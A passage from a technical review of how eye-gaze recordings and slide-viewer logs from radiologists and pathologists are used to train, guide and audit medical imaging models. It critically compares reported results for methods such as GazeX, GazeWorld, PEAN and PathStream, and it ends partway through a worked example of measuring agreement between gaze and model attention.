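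Kumar and Marttinen also trained a version with randomly generated heatmaps, a comparison that most of the gaze-guided classifiers lacked. On CheXpert, the F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.517 without heatmaps, 0.537 with random ones and 0.549 with real gaze. So more than half of the gain came from adding heatmaps of any kind. The remaining 0.012 is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.016 to 0.020. Kumar and Marttinen call the drop with random heatmaps significant, but three runs of each version can't support that. On a test with 14 abnormalities, the scores were 0.169, 0.166 and 0.172, in the same order. A rival method that blends image and text descriptions and uses no gaze scored 0.554 on CheXpert.

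Random heatmaps are also an easier opponent than a map centred on the chest, because they needn't fall on the lungs.

eCLIP can help to write reports, in a roundabout way. Given a new X-ray, it finds the five most similar reports in a collection, and a general language model, Mistral 7B, writes a new report from them. With gaze in the pretraining, a measure of how closely the findings matched the real report rose from 0.492 to 0.506. No doctor checked the reports.

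### GazeX

EGMA and eCLIP both discard the order of fixations within a sentence or a reading. Lee and colleagues, whose work on the REFLACX recordings was discussed earlier, tried to keep that order in GazeX, a model they published in July 2026. GazeX has two billion parameters and builds on Qwen2-VL, a general model that takes images and text and writes text.

#### From gaze to key frames

GazeX learns from short videos made from the gaze recordings. Each time a radiologist mentions an abnormality, software takes her fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds. It blurs them into a heatmap, groups the bright areas into clusters and computes a centre and a box for each cluster. Each cluster becomes one frame, a copy of the X-ray with that area highlighted, and a final frame highlights them all. If a radiologist looks at a cloudy patch at the base of the left lung, checks the same place on the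 right and then names the finding, the video has three frames. The recordings yielded more than 30,000 frames, or about ten per reading.

The model then practises three tasks:

- Given a finding in words, it predicts the clusters, with their centres and boxes.
- It learns to match the video for each finding with the finding, and the combined video for the whole reading with the full report.
- Given the frames in shuffled order, it restores the original order.

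Lee and colleagues describe this as learning systematic inspection, as with a checklist, but the frames cover only the moments before a radiologist named something. They leave out most of her earlier search, including places she checked and found normal without comment. The combined video also shows findings in the order she dictated them, which may differ from the order in which she noticed them.

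#### How far the five radiologists agreed

A model can learn a common gaze pattern only if radiologists inspect X-rays in related ways. To test whether they do, Lee and colleagues compared scanpaths on 41 X-rays that all five REFLACX radiologists had read. They report in a preprint that the correlation between two radiologists' scanpaths averaged 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position. One reader's position therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in another's. The scanpaths do resemble each other, but much of the remaining variation could reflect personal habit.

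A second measure compares smooth attention maps made from the clusters and ignores their order. The average similarity between radiologists was above 0.90, where 1 is identical, and GazeX scored 0.872 against the radiologists. These results look much more impressive than those from the first measure, but broad, smooth maps of the same chest overlap heavily whatever the reader is doing. Lee and colleagues don't report the similarity between readings of different X-rays, or between a reading and a plain blob over the lungs, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.90 reflects a shared response to the particular patient.

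GazeX did learn to predict gaze. Across the REFLACX test set, the positions it predicted for each finding correlated with the real ones at about 0.63 in both directions. Qwen2-VL, trained on boxes from the same gaze clusters but without the rest of the GazeX pretraining, reached 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically. (A few test X-rays may also have been in the training data under another reader's name, because the published split draws recordings at random from a group of X-rays that several radiologists had read.)

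#### Reports, questions and locations

For report writing, the researchers trained GazeX further on MIMIC-CXR, which has about 228,000 reports, some 75 times the number of gaze recordings. The main clinical score uses CheXbert, software that labels which of 14 findings a report contains. GazeX's F1 score was 0.460. If omissions and false additions were equally common, 46% of the findings in the real reports would also be in the generated ones, and vice versa. Lee and colleagues claim the highest CheXbert score only on a second, smaller collection, IU X-ray. On RadGraph, which compares the findings and the relations between them, GazeX scored 0.256 on MIMIC-CXR, a statistically significant improvement over the other models tested.

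GazeX answered 65.1% of questions about chest X-rays correctly. Its accuracy was 90.2% on whether an abnormality was present and 59.4% on which abnormality it was. When asked to draw a box around a described finding, it did about as well as a method trained specifically on boxes and much better than several general methods. Its boxes tended to be too wide, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the blurred heatmaps it learned from. Their explanation is consistent with how poorly gaze outlines small abnormalities.

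In another test, the researchers compared GazeX with the radiologists, counting a finding as present if most of the radiologists had reported it. GazeX missed 27% of these findings, and the radiologists missed 20% on average. The radiologists had an advantage, since each of them helped set the standard. Nobody has yet tested whether radiologists miss fewer findings when they use GazeX.

#### What disappears without gaze

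The question-answering comparison is the least equal. GazeX beat models up to 16 times its size, including the 32-billion-parameter versions of Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision, but only some of the models had trained on this collection of 780,000 questions. The scoring accepts an answer only if one of its phrases exactly matches a phrase in the reference answer, so a large model that had never seen the collection could answer correctly in different words and get no credit. All the rivals are medical models from 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how GazeX compares with the leading general-purpose models of late 2026.

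Tests that removed parts of GazeX should provide the better evidence. Removing any one of the three gaze tasks lowered classification and report-writing scores, and the largest drops came from removing the video task or the shuffled-order task. Using all three tasks gave significantly better results than using any smaller set.

However, removing a task also reduces how much the model trains on chest X-rays, so the version without the shuffled-order task could do worse even if gaze had no value. A fair comparison would be to train the same model for just as long on the same X-rays and dictated sentences, but with the highlighted areas moved to the wrong places or the frames in a random order from the start. Lee and colleagues don't report such a run. Their results show that the three tasks help, but not how much of that benefit depends on highlighting the areas where a radiologist looked.

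### Predicting what the radiologist sees next

GazeWorld comes closer to that comparison. *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the X-ray as a place and the scanpath as a route through it. The model divides the image into patches and describes the contents of each with a list of numbers. At each step of the scanpath, it predicts the description of the next patch the radiologist will look at. It isn't given that patch's location, so it must predict both where she will look and what will be there. A second part of the model then predicts the descriptions of all the patches she skipped.

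Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be the patches in the order she first looked at them, and U the set of patches she never looked at. The training program minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}d(\hat z_{s_i},\bar z_{s_i})+\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{p\in U}d(\hat r_p,\bar z_p)$$

Here $\hat z$ and $\hat r$ are the predicted descriptions, $\bar z$ is the target and d measures the difference between them. The targets come from a copy of the image network that changes more slowly than the original, which keeps them steady while the network learns. This training uses no disease labels.

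The model drops repeat visits to a patch, so it never learns from a radiologist's second look. The patches are also large. At the resolution used for diagnosis, the grid is 7 by 7, so each patch would be about 6 cm across on an X-ray that covers 43 cm of the patient. The large patches make the method tolerant of eye-tracker errors, but the model learns only the order in which the radiologist looked at broad regions.

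Li and colleagues repeated the training twice, once with the patches in random order and once row by row, like text on a page. All versions below started from MedCLIP, and the scores are zero-shot accuracies.

| Model | Five diseases (CheXpert) | Pneumonia | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 57.4 | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| EGMA, rerun by Li and colleagues | 57.2 | 66.9 | 63.2 |
| GazeWorld, random order | 56.1 | 61.5 | 57.0 |
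| GazeWorld, row by row | 55.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| GazeWorld, radiologist's order | 59.4 | 70.2 | 66.6 |

The extra training raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when it used the radiologist's order, but had almost no effect or did slight harm with either artificial order. This is the clearest sign from the pretraining experiments that something in the scanpath matters, because the amount of training was the same in each case.

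Li and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between repeated runs. They also don't state whether the artificial sequences contained only the patches that the radiologist had visited, so the comparison may mix the effect of order with the effect of which patches came first. They didn't try a real scanpath from a different patient's X-ray, so a typical route over any chest might have worked just as well.

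The gain also depends on the starting model. GazeWorld added only 0.3 to 1.2 points when Li and colleagues started from EGMA instead of MedCLIP, possibly because EGMA had already been trained on the same gaze recordings. But GazeWorld also scored lower when built on EGMA than when built on MedCLIP.

In the GazeWorld team's rerun, EGMA did no better than MedCLIP on the CheXpert test, whereas Ma and colleagues had reported a gain of 3.8 points. After further training on 1% of the CheXpert labels, EGMA's AUROC was 71.2 and MedCLIP's was 74.7, although Ma and colleagues had found EGMA ahead in this setting too. Careless tuning of a rival's method seems a less likely explanation because four members of the GazeWorld team had also worked on EGMA.

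GazeWorld had the highest AUROC in all nine tests with labelled data, including 78.4 in that 1% test. These comparisons are less even than those in the table above, because several of the older models use a different and older image network. GazeWorld's classifier also receives 1,536 numbers per X-ray, half from the image network and half from the added network that follows the scanpath. For this test, Li and colleagues feed the patches to the added network row by row, since no radiologist has looked at the image. The finished model therefore doesn't follow an expert's scanpath when it makes a diagnosis, and any benefit from scanpaths comes from training.

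The researchers also froze GazeWorld's image network and trained a small add-on to predict scanpaths. The combined model scored 0.489 on a measure of how well two scanpaths match, against 0.419 for the best purpose-built predictor. The test scanpaths come from the same recordings that GazeWorld trained on, and the paper doesn't mention removing the test X-rays from pretraining, so some of the lead may come from memorization.

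Nearly all of this work is on chest X-rays. One exception is *XGLASS* (2026), which uses X-rays, gaze and language to help put the slices of a CT scan in sequence.

### Gaze from the radiologist at work

Other models use a radiologist's gaze as input while the radiologist reads the image. The simplest approach is to give the gaze data to an existing model. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human-Computer Interaction in Chest X-ray Analysis using Vision and Language Model*, laid a gaze heatmap over the X-ray and gave the combined image to vision-language models with a written question or instruction. They report that this made the models more accurate. After further training with heatmaps, their own model beat other medical models at writing reports, finding errors in reports and listing possible diagnoses, but not at answering questions.

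Models that haven't been trained on heatmaps can misinterpret them. When given the heatmap, the medical model LLaVA-Med gained about one point on a text-overlap score for report writing, while the general model LLaVA-v1.5 lost 3.5 points. One LLaVA-v1.5 report described the overlay as red dots on the patient's ribcage. *RadEyeVideo* (2025) turns the gaze into a video instead, which keeps the order of fixations.

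#### A cooperative network

In *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim to have the radiologist's gaze guide the model and the model's attention map show the radiologist what she may have overlooked. Their network, VCC-Net, classifies X-rays and doesn't write reports. It closely resembles GD-ViG, the graph network that predicts a gaze map and uses it to decide which patches to connect. VCC-Net adds a penalty that makes patches with similar gaze have similar descriptions. It can also learn from mouse movements, which are much easier to record.

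On the pneumothorax X-rays, the classifier alone reached 83.2% accuracy and the full network reached 88.4%. Wu and colleagues then swapped in different attention maps.

| Attention map | Pneumothorax (gaze) | Tuberculosis (mouse) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 88.4 |
| Random | 82.4 | 90.9 |
| Radiologist's | 86.0 | 91.3 |
| Generated by the model | 88.4 | 92.4 |
| Generated and radiologist's | 88.8 | 92.6 |

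The generated maps did better than the radiologist's. Wu and colleagues explain this by pointing to X-rays where the radiologist looked at harmless structures or passed over part of the pneumothorax, while the generated map stayed on the disease. That may be right, but the network was also designed around the generated maps.

The last row matters most for a cooperative network, and in it the radiologist's gaze adds very little. The pneumothorax accuracies are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits a test set of 250 X-rays. If so, the network classified just one more X-ray correctly when her gaze was added to the generated map. On tuberculosis, random maps gave more than half of the full network's gain over the classifier alone, much as random heatmaps did for eCLIP. VCC-Net's AUROC on pneumothorax was 86.1, the same as an ordinary ResNet-101 without gaze.

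#### Working out what she is looking for

A program that could infer what a radiologist was looking for might offer help with that finding at the right moment. *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* describes RadGazeIntent, a model that estimates, for each fixation, how likely it is that the radiologist was looking for each of 13 findings. It uses a detailed description of the fixated spot, a coarse description of the whole X-ray to stand in for peripheral vision, and all earlier fixations. It doesn't use later fixations, so in principle it could run while the radiologist reads the X-ray.

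To train it, the researchers needed to know what the radiologist had in mind at each fixation, but nobody had recorded this. They inferred it from the dictation, using the three assumptions about search described earlier. Suppose a radiologist finishes a sentence about an enlarged heart at 6 seconds and one about fluid around the lung at 12 seconds. If she keeps all findings in mind at once, a fixation at 4 seconds counts as a search for both, and one at 8 seconds counts as a search for fluid only. If she works through a checklist, each finding gets its own stretch of time. The third assumption is the same as the checklist, except that every fixation in the first second counts towards all the findings.

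RadGazeIntent's F1 score was between 67% and 72% for all three versions, about 4 to 6 points above the next best model. Removing the description of the fixated spot reduced performance most, lowering the average score under the checklist assumption from 71.0 to 58.9. Removing the information about order lowered it to 66.3.

The three versions' scores can't test competing theories of how radiologists search, although the paper presents the versions as a way to do so. Each score measures how well the model reproduces labels that already assume the theory is true. The labels also miss a common kind of search. If a radiologist checks the edge of the lung for a pneumothorax, finds nothing and doesn't mention it, there is no sentence to match with her fixations there, so they either get no label or count as a search for something else.

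## Learning from how pathologists search a slide

A radiologist can search a chest X-ray almost entirely with her eyes, but a pathologist must also pan and zoom, because most of a slide is off screen at any moment. On the monitor used for PathoGaze1.0, a full-magnification view covers about 0.6 by 0.35 mm of tissue. Each pan or zoom is a choice about where to search next, so a log of them can partly replace an eye tracker.

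Because pathologists navigate the slide, they may also miss a tumour by never bringing it onto the screen, or by viewing it only at a magnification too low to reveal it.

### What a viewport log can replace

Thai and colleagues combine viewport logs with gaze to compute two measures of search, which they take from earlier work by Drew and colleagues. The first is the total amount of zooming:

$$\text{zoom}=\sum_{i=2}^{n}\left|\log_2\frac{m_i}{m_{i-1}}\right|$$

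Here $m_i$ is the magnification at fixation i. Each doubling or halving adds one, so a pathologist who goes from 2× to 16× and back to 4× scores 3 + 2 = 5. The second measure, scanning, multiplies the distance between each pair of successive fixations on the slide by the current magnification, adds up the results, and divides the total by the width of the viewing area. Scanning rises when a pathologist keeps her eyes still and drags new tissue past them, even though an ordinary eye-movement record would show almost no movement. Drew and colleagues found that more scanning went with more accurate diagnoses of breast slides, but more zooming did not.

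A viewport log is cheap and easy to collect because it needs no extra equipment or calibration, but it can't show which part of the view the pathologist was examining. Networks usually process a slide in small square tiles, often 224 pixels wide. A full-screen view at full magnification contains about 73 of these tiles, and the log gives them all the same weight.

An eye tracker can narrow this down, but how far depends on the magnification. The average error in the first PathoGaze1.0 experiment was about 52 pixels on the screen. At full magnification, that is less than a quarter of a tile's width. If the pathologist zooms out to an eighth of full magnification, the same tile is 28 pixels wide, and the error is nearly two tile widths.

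### PathoGaze1.0

PathoGaze1.0 records gaze, viewports, mouse movements and diagnoses together. It contains 171,909 fixations by 11 pathologists on 397 slides, from 18.7 hours of reading. The lymph node slides come from CAMELYON16, a public collection that researchers often use to test AI. The collection includes tumour outlines, so anyone can check whether a fixation landed on cancer.

The dataset combines two experiments. In the first, ten pathologists each read the same 60 slides, 45 of which contained cancer, and marked the tissue that had led to their diagnosis. Because they all read the same slides, the readers can be compared. In the second, nine pathologists each read their own set of 60 slides, 24 of them with cancer, which gives a training program many more examples of tissue. In the second experiment, the software logged 254,369 viewport changes, about 470 per reading, compared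 with about 159 fixations.

The eye tracker and the slide viewer keep separate records, so Thai and colleagues match them by timestamp. If the viewer logged nothing at the moment of a fixation, they estimate the viewport from the entries just before and after it.

Pathologists often stop searching a slide before they have looked at all the cancer. One participant correctly diagnosed a slide with a deposit 2.3 mm across after fixating only part of the tumour tissue. A training program shouldn't treat all unviewed tissue as healthy or all viewed tissue as cancerous.

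Many earlier pathology recordings cover only 20 to 32 slides, and researchers often have to request access to them. PathoGaze1.0 is public and much larger, but all its pathologists work at one American hospital. They also missed about half or more of the small deposits, so their gaze is not a complete guide to where the cancer is.

### PEAN

*Deep learning quantifies pathologists’ visual patterns for whole slide image diagnosis* (Nan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of gaze as supervision for slide diagnosis. Its model, PEAN, sorts skin slides into five categories: ordinary moles, seborrhoeic keratosis (a common harmless growth), melanoma and two other skin cancers. The researchers had 5,881 slides from two hospitals and recorded the gaze of five pathologists reading about a quarter of them.

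A preprint of the work, *Decoding Expertise from Pathologists' Diagnostic Processes on Whole Slide Images*, describes the method in detail. The software discards gaze that falls outside the tissue and readings taken while the eye is moving fast. It groups the rest into regions where the pathologist lingered, and the ordered regions within one screen-sized window form a trajectory. Each region t in a trajectory of T regions then gets a target value:

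$$c_t=\left(\lambda_1\,\beta_1^{\,\bar n/n_t}+\lambda_2\,\beta_2^{\,r_t/\bar r}\right)\beta^{\,T-t}$$

In this formula, $n_t$ is the number of gaze readings in the region and $r_t$ is its average distance from the other regions in the window. The barred symbols are averages over the slide. The β terms are positive and at most 1, and the two weights λ add up to 1. A region therefore scores higher if the pathologist looked at it longer, if it is close to other regions she viewed, and if she reached it later in the sequence.

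For example, suppose the last β term is 0.9, the other β terms are 0.5 and both weights are 0.5. A region has twice the average number of gaze readings, lies at the average distance from the others and comes two places before the end. Its value is (0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.81, or 0.49. If it had half the average number of readings, its value would be 0.30.

These targets exist only for slides that a pathologist has read with an eye tracker, so a network learns to predict them from the tissue itself. It receives each region at two magnifications, together with the surrounding window. It also trains on random trajectories and on trajectories that another part of PEAN generates, all with a target of zero, so it has to learn what distinguishes the places where pathologists stopped from other tissue. The network can then compute an "expertise value" for each patch of any new slide without an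 eye tracker. Despite its name, this value measures how much a patch resembles tissue that held a pathologist's gaze, so a harmless but puzzling patch could score highly.

PEAN then estimates how likely each patch is to show each disease and adds the expertise value to that probability. It keeps the highest-scoring patches for each disease and combines them into a diagnosis. This stage learns from the diagnosis in the hospital's report, and gaze only helps to select the patches.

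#### The cost of the gaze data

Nan and colleagues report in a preprint that a pathologist took an average of 36.5 seconds to annotate a slide by viewing it with eye tracking, 4% of the 14.2 minutes needed to outline the disease by hand.

That comparison is for one reading of one slide, but the team collected 3,978 readings of about 1,565 slides, or roughly 2.5 per slide. That makes about 93 seconds of viewing per slide, or 11% of the time needed to draw outlines. The researchers also recalibrated the eye tracker before every slide, which would add time if the 36.5 seconds cover only the reading. Even so, eye tracking takes much less time than drawing outlines.

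#### Gaze or a better encoder

The published accuracy is 96.3%, with an AUROC of 0.992, on slides from the hospital that supplied the training data. In the preprint, the figures were 93.1% and 0.984. The image encoder, the network that turns each patch into a list of numbers for the rest of the model to process, also changed between versions, so the improvement can't be attributed to better use of gaze. The preprint used ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, while the published figures come from a model that used CONCH, which was trained on pathology images and their descriptions.

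The published results for each disease make it possible to separate the two effects. The table gives the percentage of slides that each model classified correctly, averaged over the five categories so that a rare cancer counts as much as a common harmless growth. HSL learned from hand-drawn outlines, and IB-MIL learned only from each slide's diagnosis.

| Model | Encoder | Hospital that supplied the training data | Second hospital |
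|---|---|---|---|
| PEAN (gaze) | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 71.2 |
| HSL (outlines) | ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 66.6 |
| IB-MIL (diagnoses only) | ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 58.5 |
| PEAN (gaze) | CONCH | 90.7 | 89.5 |
| HSL (outlines) | CONCH | 84.6 | 81.4 |
| IB-MIL (diagnoses only) | CONCH | 81.3 | 81.2 |

Changing the encoder from ResNet-50 to CONCH raised PEAN's score by 11 points at the first hospital and 18 at the second. With CONCH in every model, PEAN scored 6 and 8 points higher than HSL. The encoder therefore made more difference than the choice between gaze and outlines, and HSL with CONCH beat PEAN with ResNet-50 at both hospitals. The encoder mattered most for melanoma, where the change raised the share of cases PEAN recognised from 57% to 84% at the first hospital and from 40% to 88% at the second.

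PEAN's lead over HSL can't all be credited to gaze either, because the models also differ in how they choose and combine patches. A better test kept the model, encoder and slides the same but used only 30% of the gaze data. For the other slides, PEAN learned from the images and diagnoses alone. Accuracy at the first hospital fell from 96.3% with all the gaze data to 93.1%. This is decent evidence that gaze helps, although the reduced version also trained in two phases instead of one.

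PEAN also did well on 100 slides from each of two other hospitals, getting 94 and 96 right. HSL, the best of the other models, got 90 and 92 right, but a four-slide difference is small in a test of that size.

The preprint also reports a test of PEAN with only 30 training slides per category and the older encoder. PEAN's accuracy at the second hospital fell from 85.5% to 66.0%, and its lead over HSL shrank from 8.8 points to 2.3. In this test, gaze data did not make up for the lack of a varied collection of slides, although the preprint recommends PEAN for small datasets.

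#### One pathologist or five

The only available figures on how much it helps to pool several pathologists' gaze are from the preprint. The preprint compares six versions of PEAN trained on the slides that all five pathologists had read. Five versions each learned from one pathologist's gaze, and the sixth learned from all five pathologists.

The pooled version had an accuracy of 92.0% at the first hospital and 74.7% at the second. The best single-pathologist version was 1.5 and 2.4 points lower, respectively. One explanation is that pooling shows which regions several experts look at and dilutes each person's habits. But the pooled version also learned from five times as many recordings, so five readings by the same pathologist might have produced part of the gain.

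The single-pathologist versions differed from one another, so a developer who recorded only one pathologist could end up with one of the weaker versions. The best of the five is a demanding comparison for the pooled version, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which pathologist to choose.

### Gaze against viewport logs

PEAN shows that gaze can help, but not whether a free viewport log would help as much. *Pathologists’ Routine Fixations Can Be Used to Supervise Lymph Node Deep Learning* (Ling, Thai and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison using the ten pathologists' readings of 60 lymph node slides. Its method, DeepPFNet, builds a map of each pathologist's fixations on a slide. It takes example tiles of tumour from the areas the map highlights, and example tiles of healthy tissue from anywhere in the tissue on cancer-free slides. An ordinary image network then learns to tell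 the two apart. Training requires knowing which slides are free of cancer, but nobody has to outline the tumours.

| Source of the tumour tiles | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Viewport logs | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Clustering | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Fixations did best on both measures, as one would expect if pathologists aren't examining most of the tissue in a typical view. But the gap in AUROC is much smaller than the gap in F1. The viewport model's F1 may therefore be lower partly because of a poor cut-off for calling a tile cancerous, which is easier to fix than poor ranking.

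The comparison covers one type of tissue and readers from one hospital. Lymph nodes may also favour eye tracking over viewport logs, because a tumour deposit can be a tiny part of the view. If a tumour fills the screen, both methods would identify much the same tissue. Thai and colleagues cite work by Chakraborty and colleagues in which viewport data alone was enough to train a tumour detector.

When Ling and colleagues took healthy training tiles only from the parts of healthy slides where pathologists had looked, the model detected more of the tumour tiles, but its F1 fell by 0.06 and its AUROC by 0.03. This is probably because pathologists look at unusual tissue on a healthy slide, so the model was trained on too few examples of ordinary tissue and raised more false alarms.

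The researchers improved the training labels without recording more gaze. They used a trained model to classify the rest of the tissue on the training slides, then added the places it identified to the fixation maps. Retraining on the larger maps raised F1 by 0.04. The added places partly make up for pathologists stopping before they have viewed the whole tumour. For diagnosing whole slides, however, adding fixations to a model that had learned from slide labels raised F1 and AUROC by only 0.01 each.

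### Finding regions in skin biopsies

Viewport logs can be useful even without gaze recordings. Ghezloo, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns*, trained a network to find the important regions of skin biopsies from logs alone. Their logs cover 172 biopsies of moles and melanomas, each read by five pathologists on average.

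They kept three kinds of view from the logs:

- Zoom peaks are views at a higher magnification than the ones just before and after.
- Slow pans are small movements at a constant magnification.
- Long stops are views that the pathologist held for more than two seconds but less than a minute.

The researchers use "fixations" to mean long pauses in moving the slide, during which the eyes may move many times. They excluded views at 5× or below, which take in too much tissue, and readings in which the diagnosis was more than one grade away from an expert panel's. Building the training data therefore requires a reference diagnosis. They combined the remaining views into a heatmap, weighting each pixel by how long it was on screen, and trained a network to predict the heatmap from the biopsy image.

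On new biopsies, 27% of the area that the network highlighted was also in the pathologists' heatmap, and the network highlighted 53% of the heatmap's area. An older method based on colour and texture scored 8% and 42%. These scores are low, but a heatmap of what was on screen isn't a very good standard to score against. The network may highlight a relevant area that the pathologists didn't need to visit, and each rectangular view includes tissue and blank glass that they ignored. A more direct test would have compared the network's highlighted areas with the box that the expert panel had drawn around the most important region of each biopsy.

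The predicted heatmaps modestly improved diagnosis. When Ghezloo and colleagues added them to the input of a separate model that sorted biopsies into four grades, its average F1 over five training runs rose from 0.59 to 0.63. This model can grade a new patient's biopsy without a viewport log.

How useful a log is for training also depends on who produced it. Heatmaps from the expert panel highlighted a few small regions, while those from community pathologists were more scattered. A network trained on the panel's heatmaps raised fewer false alarms. Experts who move quickly to the important tissue produce less noisy training data, even without eye tracking.

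### Finding dividing cells

A region detector can tolerate some error, but counting mitoses requires finding individual cells. A mitosis is a dividing cell, and the number of mitoses helps pathologists grade a tumour. In *Supporting Mitosis Detection AI Training with Inter-Observer Eye-Gaze Consistencies*, Gu, Day and colleagues (2024) tried to locate mitoses by pooling gaze data from 14 people with no medical background. The participants had about half an hour of training and had to pass a test. Each viewed 800 images of brain tumour tissue, with a stain that turns mitoses brown, and reported how many mitoses they saw.

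The software added up everyone's gaze, discarded weak or small spots and labelled the centre of each remaining spot as a mitosis. Only 32% of the labels were real mitoses with three viewers, compared with 68% with all 14. The labels from all 14 viewers covered 86% of the mitoses that pathologists had marked. Pooling helped here because different people's stray glances seldom land in the same place.

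Gu and colleagues then trained networks on three sets of labels and tested them on a slide from another patient, which had 380 mitoses.

| Training labels | Detections that were real | Mitoses found |
|---|---|---|
| Brown spots, picked out by software | 79% | 47% |
| Gaze of 14 viewers | 83% | 61% |
| Pathologists' marks | 85% | 72% |

The network trained on colour-based labels found fewer mitoses than the one trained on pathologists' marks, and training on gaze labels closed more than half of that gap, even though the gaze and colour labels were about equally accurate overall. Gu and colleagues suggest that brown debris misled the network trained on colour, while human viewers could often tell it from a mitosis.

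But pooling removes much of the time saved. Each person looked at an image for about 2.6 seconds, so 14 people spent 37 seconds in total. In the qualifying test, one person took about 10 seconds to mark the mitoses in an image by hand. Gaze would save labour only if it came from work that many people were already doing, and hospitals don't normally have 14 pathologists read the same tissue. The experiment also doesn't show what expert gaze would contribute.

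An earlier approach, which Gu and colleagues attribute to Mariam and colleagues, did not need pooling. Pathologists stared at each keratin pearl, the structure to be detected, for one to two seconds. The resulting detector performed about as well as one trained on conventional labels. But staring on purpose is a form of annotation, much like tracing brain tumours with the eyes.

### Models trained on whole examinations

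The methods so far represent a reading as a set of locations. Two recent projects try to teach a model how an examination proceeds over time, using viewport logs, which can capture every pan and zoom.

*Pathology-CoT* (2025) adds the reason for each move, which a log leaves out. Its recorder runs inside standard slide viewers and turns the raw log into simple commands. "Inspect" and "peek" describe how the pathologist viewed an area, at one of a few fixed magnifications, and a box marks the area. An AI model drafts an explanation of why each area matters, and a person reviews the draft. Producing this record of where to look and why was six times as fast as writing the same material by hand.

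The researchers used these pairs to build Pathology-o3, an agent that first proposes regions worth examining and then reasons about what they contain. The recorded navigation comes from experts, but the reasons begin as an AI model's guesses. A reviewer can reject a wrong explanation but may well accept a plausible one that is unrelated to why the pathologist stopped there.

In *PathStream* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the pathologist navigates the slide while a model processes the on-screen view. The model describes new tissue when it appears, produces no text while the view is much the same, and gives a diagnosis at the end. To create the training data, five pathologists examined 1,791 slides from ten organs, one pathologist per slide, while viewing software logged the viewport ten times a second. A sixth pathologist checked every diagnosis. The researchers turned each log into a video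 with one frame per second, and pathologists marked each frame that showed something new and described it. A typical examination had 22 such frames.

PathStream builds on Qwen3-VL, a general four-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. Training penalises it for producing text or staying silent at the wrong time, for poor descriptions and for a wrong diagnosis. Software also matches the pathologist's final findings to the earlier frames and descriptions that support them, and a fourth penalty grows if PathStream's attention weights stray from that evidence while it writes its diagnosis. A second stage of training puts more emphasis on the diagnosis.

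The table gives results on 403 examinations that Liao and colleagues kept out of training. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Timing | Descriptions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing model for each task | 78.8 | 36.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-VL trained on the same examinations | 94.0 | 48.4 | 62.8 |
| PathStream, first stage | 94.6 | 48.8 | 68.2 |
| PathStream, both stages | 95.1 | 51.6 | 77.9 |
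| First stage without description training | 92.4 | 26.0 | 34.5 |

For the diagnosis score, another AI model, GPT-6-luna, rates how well each generated diagnosis agrees with the pathologist's, so the score isn't the percentage of correct diagnoses. Pathologists reviewed a sample of the outputs, and their judgements were consistent with the scores.

Training on the recorded examinations accounts for most of the improvement over existing models. PathStream still scored 15.1 points higher on diagnosis than Qwen3-VL trained on the same data. Qwen3-VL had the same first stage without the attention penalty, which added 5.5 of those points, and didn't get the second stage, which added the other 9.7. Removing the pathologists' written descriptions cut PathStream's diagnosis score by half (last row of the table), although the model was still given the same views in the same order.

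PathStream also worked on slides from outside its training data, which covered ten organs but not skin. It scored 72.9 for diagnosis on 83 slides from three other medical centres and 65.9 on 90 of the PEAN skin slides. Qwen3-VL, trained on the same examinations, scored 49.2 and 46.0 on these two sets.

In every test, however, PathStream received a route that a pathologist had chosen, even when the experiments removed parts of its training. If she zooms in on a tumour and stays there, she has already done much of the diagnostic work, and the model can't describe tissue she never views. Testing PathStream on the same views in a shuffled order, or on a route chosen by software, would show how much it gains from following an expert.

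A model can also learn to navigate a slide without records of how people search one. *Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaptivePath, a system trained on 6,352 image patches. An AI model labelled each patch as normal or abnormal, and six pathologists corrected the labels. The system chooses where to look within a patch and how large an area to take in, and is rewarded when a look makes its classification more accurate. On a whole slide, it starts at low magnification and zooms in on the most suspicious regions. It identified the cancer subtype correctly on 80.1% of slides in a test covering six groups of cancers. In a separate test, pathologists who saw only the views it selected reached 82.9% accuracy.

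AdaptivePath and PathStream did different tasks, so their scores don't show which kind of training is better. But AdaptivePath's labels took much less expert effort than recording and annotating 1,791 examinations. Training on expert navigation would have to beat AdaptivePath's kind of training on the same slides to justify the extra effort.

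## Checking a model against where experts look

Gaze recordings can also be used to check a model that was trained without them. An auditor computes the model's attention map for an image that an expert read while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then measures how closely the map resembles the expert's gaze heatmap. Close agreement over many images suggests that the model relies on the same evidence as the expert, and disagreement suggests that it relies on a shortcut, though either inference can be wrong.

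The most common attention map is Grad-CAM. Like the map in *Follow My Eye*, it is a weighted sum of the grids of responses in the network's last stage. Each grid's weight is how much the disease score would change, on average, if a response in that grid rose slightly. Grad-CAM then sets any negative values in the sum to zero. The result is often only about ten cells wide, so the auditor must enlarge it to match the gaze heatmap. Grad-CAM also gives a separate map for each disease, whereas a gaze heatmap usually covers a whole reading, so the auditor must decide how to combine the maps.

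### Measuring agreement

Suppose an X-ray has only four quarters, and a radiologist makes ten equally long fixations on it. Each column below adds up to 1.

| Quarter | Radiologist's gaze (G) | Model's attention (M) | Average gaze on all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Upper right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Lower left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
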